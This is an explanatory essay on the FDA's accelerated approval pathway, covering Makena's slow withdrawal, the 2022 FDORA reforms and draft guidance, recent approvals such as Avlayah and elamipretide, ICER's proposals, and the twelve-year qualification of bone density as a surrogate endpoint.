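Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how long a failed drug can stay on sale. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial had already begun, but American women could soon get the drug from their doctors, and the investigators ended up recruiting mostly in other countries. In 2019 they reported that, among about 1,700 women, the drug had reduced neither early births nor serious illness in newborns.

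The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested it and the approval didn't end until April 2023, 30 months later. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that companies have fought such a proposal only two other times. Withdrawal took 11 months for bevacizumab in breast cancer and seven months for the myeloma drug melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto). Only Pepaxto went through the faster procedure that Congress created in 2022, so its speed is encouraging but only weak evidence that the procedure shortens withdrawals.

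A faster procedure would have shortened only the last part of Makena's 12 years on the market, because the trial took up about eight of them.

### The 2022 reform act and the FDA's drafts

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022. The FDA could already withdraw a drug if the company failed to pursue its trial with due diligence, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) points out. FDORA lets the agency set enrolment targets and deadlines in advance and use the faster withdrawal procedure against a company that misses them. Companies must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also created a council to keep the FDA's decisions consistent. The council must publish an annual report, such as FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

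FDORA lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval but does not oblige the agency to do so, according to Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is* (2025). The FDA had already begun to demand this of some companies (AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*).

In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA says it will generally require a trial to be under way, which means three things:

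- The trial has a completion date consistent with diligent work.
- The company's progress gives good reason to expect that it will finish on time.
- Patients have begun to enrol in the part of the trial that tests clinical benefit.

The FDA sets no minimum number of patients for a confirmatory trial to count as underway. Companies propose benchmarks, such as how many patients and hospitals will have joined by the approval date, and the FDA may still approve a drug that misses them if it accepts the company's explanation. If recruitment after approval looks especially hard, the agency may require full enrolment first. Makena's confirmatory trial had started before approval and might have counted as underway, so only a requirement for full enrolment would clearly have helped.

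The FDA may make exceptions for very rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event, such as an outbreak. Neither this draft nor the broader one from December 2024 is binding, and neither was final in May 2026.

Requiring trials to be under way should still work fairly well if many more drugs arrive, because each company has to organize and pay for its trial before it can sell its drug. The main limit is the supply of patients. If 3,000 people a year are willing to join trials for a disease and each trial needs 600, only five trials can fill up in a year, and other companies would have to wait, even those with good drugs.

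The rule does not shorten the trials. Suppose the FDA grants 20 accelerated approvals a year and each takes three years to resolve. At any time, 60 unproven drugs are on the market, and if 31 percent of them help, about 41 do not. If the FDA granted 60 approvals a year and only 15 percent of the drugs helped, 180 unproven drugs would be on the market and 153 would not help. To reduce the 153 to 41, the FDA would have to resolve each case in about ten months, which is less time than most survival trials take.

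### How the FDA has used its powers

The FDA followed the new approach in 2026 when it granted accelerated approval to Avlayah, Denali Therapeutics' drug for Hunter syndrome. Children with this inherited disease lack an enzyme that breaks down certain sugars. One of these sugars, heparan sulfate, builds up and damages the brain. Avlayah carries the missing enzyme into the brain, and the FDA approved it because it lowered heparan sulfate in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord.

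The trial had 47 children and no control group. After 24 weeks, heparan sulfate had fallen by an average of 91 percent in the 44 who were measured. None of the children had a normal level at the start, and 93 percent did at week 24 (Consultant360's *FDA Approves Avlayah tividenofusp alfa eknm neurologic manifestations Hunter syndrome*). RTTNews' *Denali Wins FDA Approval for Avlayah for Hunter Syndrome* reports that a confirmatory trial was already running.

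This surrogate is better supported than most. The genetic defect directly causes the sugar to accumulate, and the drug removed nearly all of the excess. The approval also covers only children whose brains are not yet badly damaged, which reduces the risk of treating them too late. But the sugar level in spinal fluid may not reflect what happens inside brain cells, and only the confirmatory trial can show how much ability the children keep.

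The FDA was more lenient with elamipretide (Forzinity), a drug for Barth syndrome, a heart and muscle disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The drug had failed in the randomized part of its trial. The FDA turned down Stealth BioTherapeutics' application for traditional approval, then suggested that the company use the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee as a surrogate. It granted accelerated approval on that basis in September 2025 and let the company wait until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. An exception is easy to defend when there are so few patients, but it would be harder to limit if many small companies asked for the same one.

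The FDA can also decline to use its powers. Anbil (2026) argues in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* that the faster withdrawal procedure is meant for cases where a confirmatory trial misses its main goal, yet the agency gave Elevidys traditional approval after such a result. In 2025, after patients had died, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the treatment but did not use the withdrawal procedure. Families protested, and the agency let shipments resume for boys who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues take this as a reason to follow the formal steps, which let patients comment.

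FDORA also leaves a large gap. It does not apply to regular approvals based on surrogates, which outnumber accelerated ones in cancer.

### ICER's proposals

ICER published its proposals in April 2026, after interviews with 15 people and a meeting attended mainly by insurers and drug companies. They are better evidence of what these groups would accept than of what would work. The table gives the main ones, with a judgment of how each would cope with many more drugs:

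| Proposal | If many more drugs arrived |
|---|---|
| Assess each surrogate systematically and publish how much benefit it should predict | Good, because one assessment can cover many similar drugs |
| Publish a report when a confirmatory trial fails | Good, because later companies could avoid the same mistake |
| Start withdrawal when a company misses its deadline without an acceptable reason | Fairly good, though staff must still judge the reason |
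| Review whole classes of drugs where the evidence is weakest | Fairly good, if the FDA has enough staff |
| Hold an advisory committee meeting for every accelerated approval | Poor, because independent experts are scarce |
| Obtain patients' informed consent | Useful to patients, but no effect on how many drugs fail |
| Link the price to the expected benefit | Good, because it makes weak drugs less profitable |

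Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest using a method by Ciani and colleagues for the first proposal. Reviewers ask what kind of evidence connects the surrogate to the outcome, then how strong the association is, and then how much clinical benefit a given change in the surrogate should bring. The FDA would publish the answer before the confirmatory trial, so that a company could not settle for a smaller benefit afterwards. This might have changed the decision on eteplirsen. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10 percent of normal, and the drug produced less than 1 percent.

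Requiring a minimum effect on the surrogate would screen out only weak drugs. The people ICER interviewed said a large effect on the surrogate was a sign that a drug's benefit would later be confirmed. This rule of thumb is reasonable only while large effects are unusual, and pelacarsen would have met almost any minimum.

The proposal to tie a drug's price to its chance of working would discourage companies from developing drugs that are unlikely to help. If a proven drug would be worth $100,000 a year, an insurer might pay $31,000 for one with a 31 percent chance of working and $15,000 for one with a 15 percent chance. ICER would also have companies refund part of the price when patients do not benefit. However, insurers told ICER that some companies had cancelled refund contracts when their drugs did badly, and a bankrupt company cannot pay refunds. Lower early prices would also hurt small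 companies that pay for their confirmatory trials out of sales. Kaltenboeck and colleagues say that federal pricing rules would have to change before prices could rise or fall with the evidence.

In Europe, a conditional marketing authorization for an unproven drug lasts one year, and the company must apply each year to renew it, so regulators can regularly review the evidence. (Kaltenboeck and colleagues say it lasts five years, which is the initial term of an ordinary European authorization.) In the United States, a drug stays on the market until the FDA or the company withdraws it. The European rule should therefore work better when many trials are late, but only if regulators are willing to refuse renewal. Annual reviews also take staff time, and the FDA has recently lost staff to layoffs.

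### Twelve years to qualify bone density

The FDA could make better use of its limited staff by establishing which surrogates are reliable before companies apply. Congress created a formal Biomarker Qualification Program for this in 2016. Once the FDA qualifies a surrogate for a stated use, any company may rely on it. According to a case study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), the FDA has so far qualified one surrogate for main trials through the program, bone mineral density in osteoporosis.

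Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it. In 2013 a group of academics began collecting individual patient data from 50 randomized trials with more than 150,000 participants. The data belonged to many companies, some of which had merged or sold their drugs, and assembling and analysing them took until 2018. For both spinal and other fractures, at least one measure of bone density had an R-squared above 0.65. The group first wrote to the FDA in 2018, and the agency qualified bone density as a surrogate on 19 December 2025.

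A trial that counts fractures needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, often runs for three to five years and usually costs more than $500 million. IFP expects a bone density trial to need 500 to 1,000 people, take less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. Despite these large potential savings, the whole validation project had only about $2 million, because any company can use the result and none can own it. Of the five biomarkers now moving through the program, two have private sponsors. Both are measures of liver stiffness, and each sponsor owns the measuring technology.

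IFP blames scattered trial data, lack of funding and slow FDA review. Public money and a shared archive of trial results would address the first two problems and would cost little compared with a single fracture trial. Companies could be required to deposit their data as a condition of approval, so that later researchers wouldn't have to spend years negotiating for it.

Faster qualification could let through a drug like fluoride, which raises bone density but did not reduce fractures, because it also makes bone more brittle. IFP considers fluoride exceptional because it changes the chemistry of bone directly, while other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or remove bone. IFP adds that animal tests would now catch such a drug. That is probably right for fluoride, but a drug with a new mechanism might weaken bone in a way those tests miss. The FDA could accept a qualified surrogate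 only for the mechanisms that past trials covered and ask for fracture data on anything else. It would need some of those fracture trials anyway, because if every company switches to bone density, nobody will collect the data to check whether it still predicts fractures.

### Keeping an outcome out of the designer's reach

Developers of machine learning models withhold some data during training, then test the model on that data to check whether its high scores are real. A regulator could do something similar with drugs, for example by having an independent laboratory store blood samples from a trial and measure several markers in them after the trial ends. Because the company would not know in advance which markers would be measured, it could not select its molecule to do well on them.

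Nobody appears to have proposed judging drugs for approval on markers hidden from companies. Neither the FDA's drafts nor ICER's list includes the idea, and the FDA encourages companies to agree on endpoints with it early. One practical problem is that a company cannot work out how many patients it needs without knowing what the trial will measure. Another is that each decision would reveal more of the markers, and companies would start to select for them. Hidden markers would also still be proxies. They might be more useful for detecting side effects, such as the rise in aldosterone with torcetrapib.

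Survival can be a good test even when companies know about it in advance, because they have few ways to improve the result other than keeping patients alive. A confirmatory trial with a clinical endpoint is therefore the closest thing drug regulation has to a held-out test. For example, the FDA once required cardiovascular outcome trials for diabetes drugs, which companies had chosen for their effect on blood sugar. If the FDA accepts a second surrogate as confirmation, the trial no longer provides this check.

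If enough ineffective drugs are tested, some will pass even a good trial by chance. At the usual significance level, a drug with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. In June 2026 the FDA issued revised draft guidance that emphasizes when one trial can be enough if other evidence supports it (Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026)). That other evidence adds little protection if it is only a change in a surrogate that the drug was designed to produce.

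### The cost of waiting

Stricter rules would also delay drugs that work. A modelling study cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues estimated that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each, though some will have gained far more. Merck says the pathway made its immunotherapy pembrolizumab (Keytruda) available about three years earlier than the traditional route would have. By February 2024, 14 of the drug's 18 accelerated approvals had converted to traditional approval and two had been withdrawn, according to Anbil.

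Some failures are also a sign that the FDA is taking worthwhile risks. Agency officials worried that if every accelerated approval were confirmed, "then the bar's too high" (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Under Review By US FDA*). The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, responded to ICER's report that the pathway is "largely working as intended". In a Reuters article carried by Newsmax, ICER's president, Sarah Emond, acknowledged that some people fear tougher standards are already reducing approvals.

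The case for early access is strong when a disease is fatal and has no treatment. Suppose a drug has a 15 percent chance of adding a year of life and otherwise does nothing. A patient who takes it gains about eight weeks on average, while one who dies waiting for the confirmatory trial gains nothing. So early access can be worthwhile even if most such drugs fail. But if the drug shortens life by more than about nine weeks whenever it doesn't work, patients lose time on average. Nobody can tell from the surrogate alone whether the drug does this harm.

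The people ICER interviewed all rejected going further and approving drugs on safety data alone. Insurers might not have to cover such drugs, so only people who could pay would get them, and companies would have little reason to find out whether they worked. Requiring a confirmatory trial to be well under way before approval delays access much less than waiting for its results. Patients with common diseases that already have good treatments, such as high cholesterol, lose less by waiting for the results, and a small unnoticed harm could affect millions of them.
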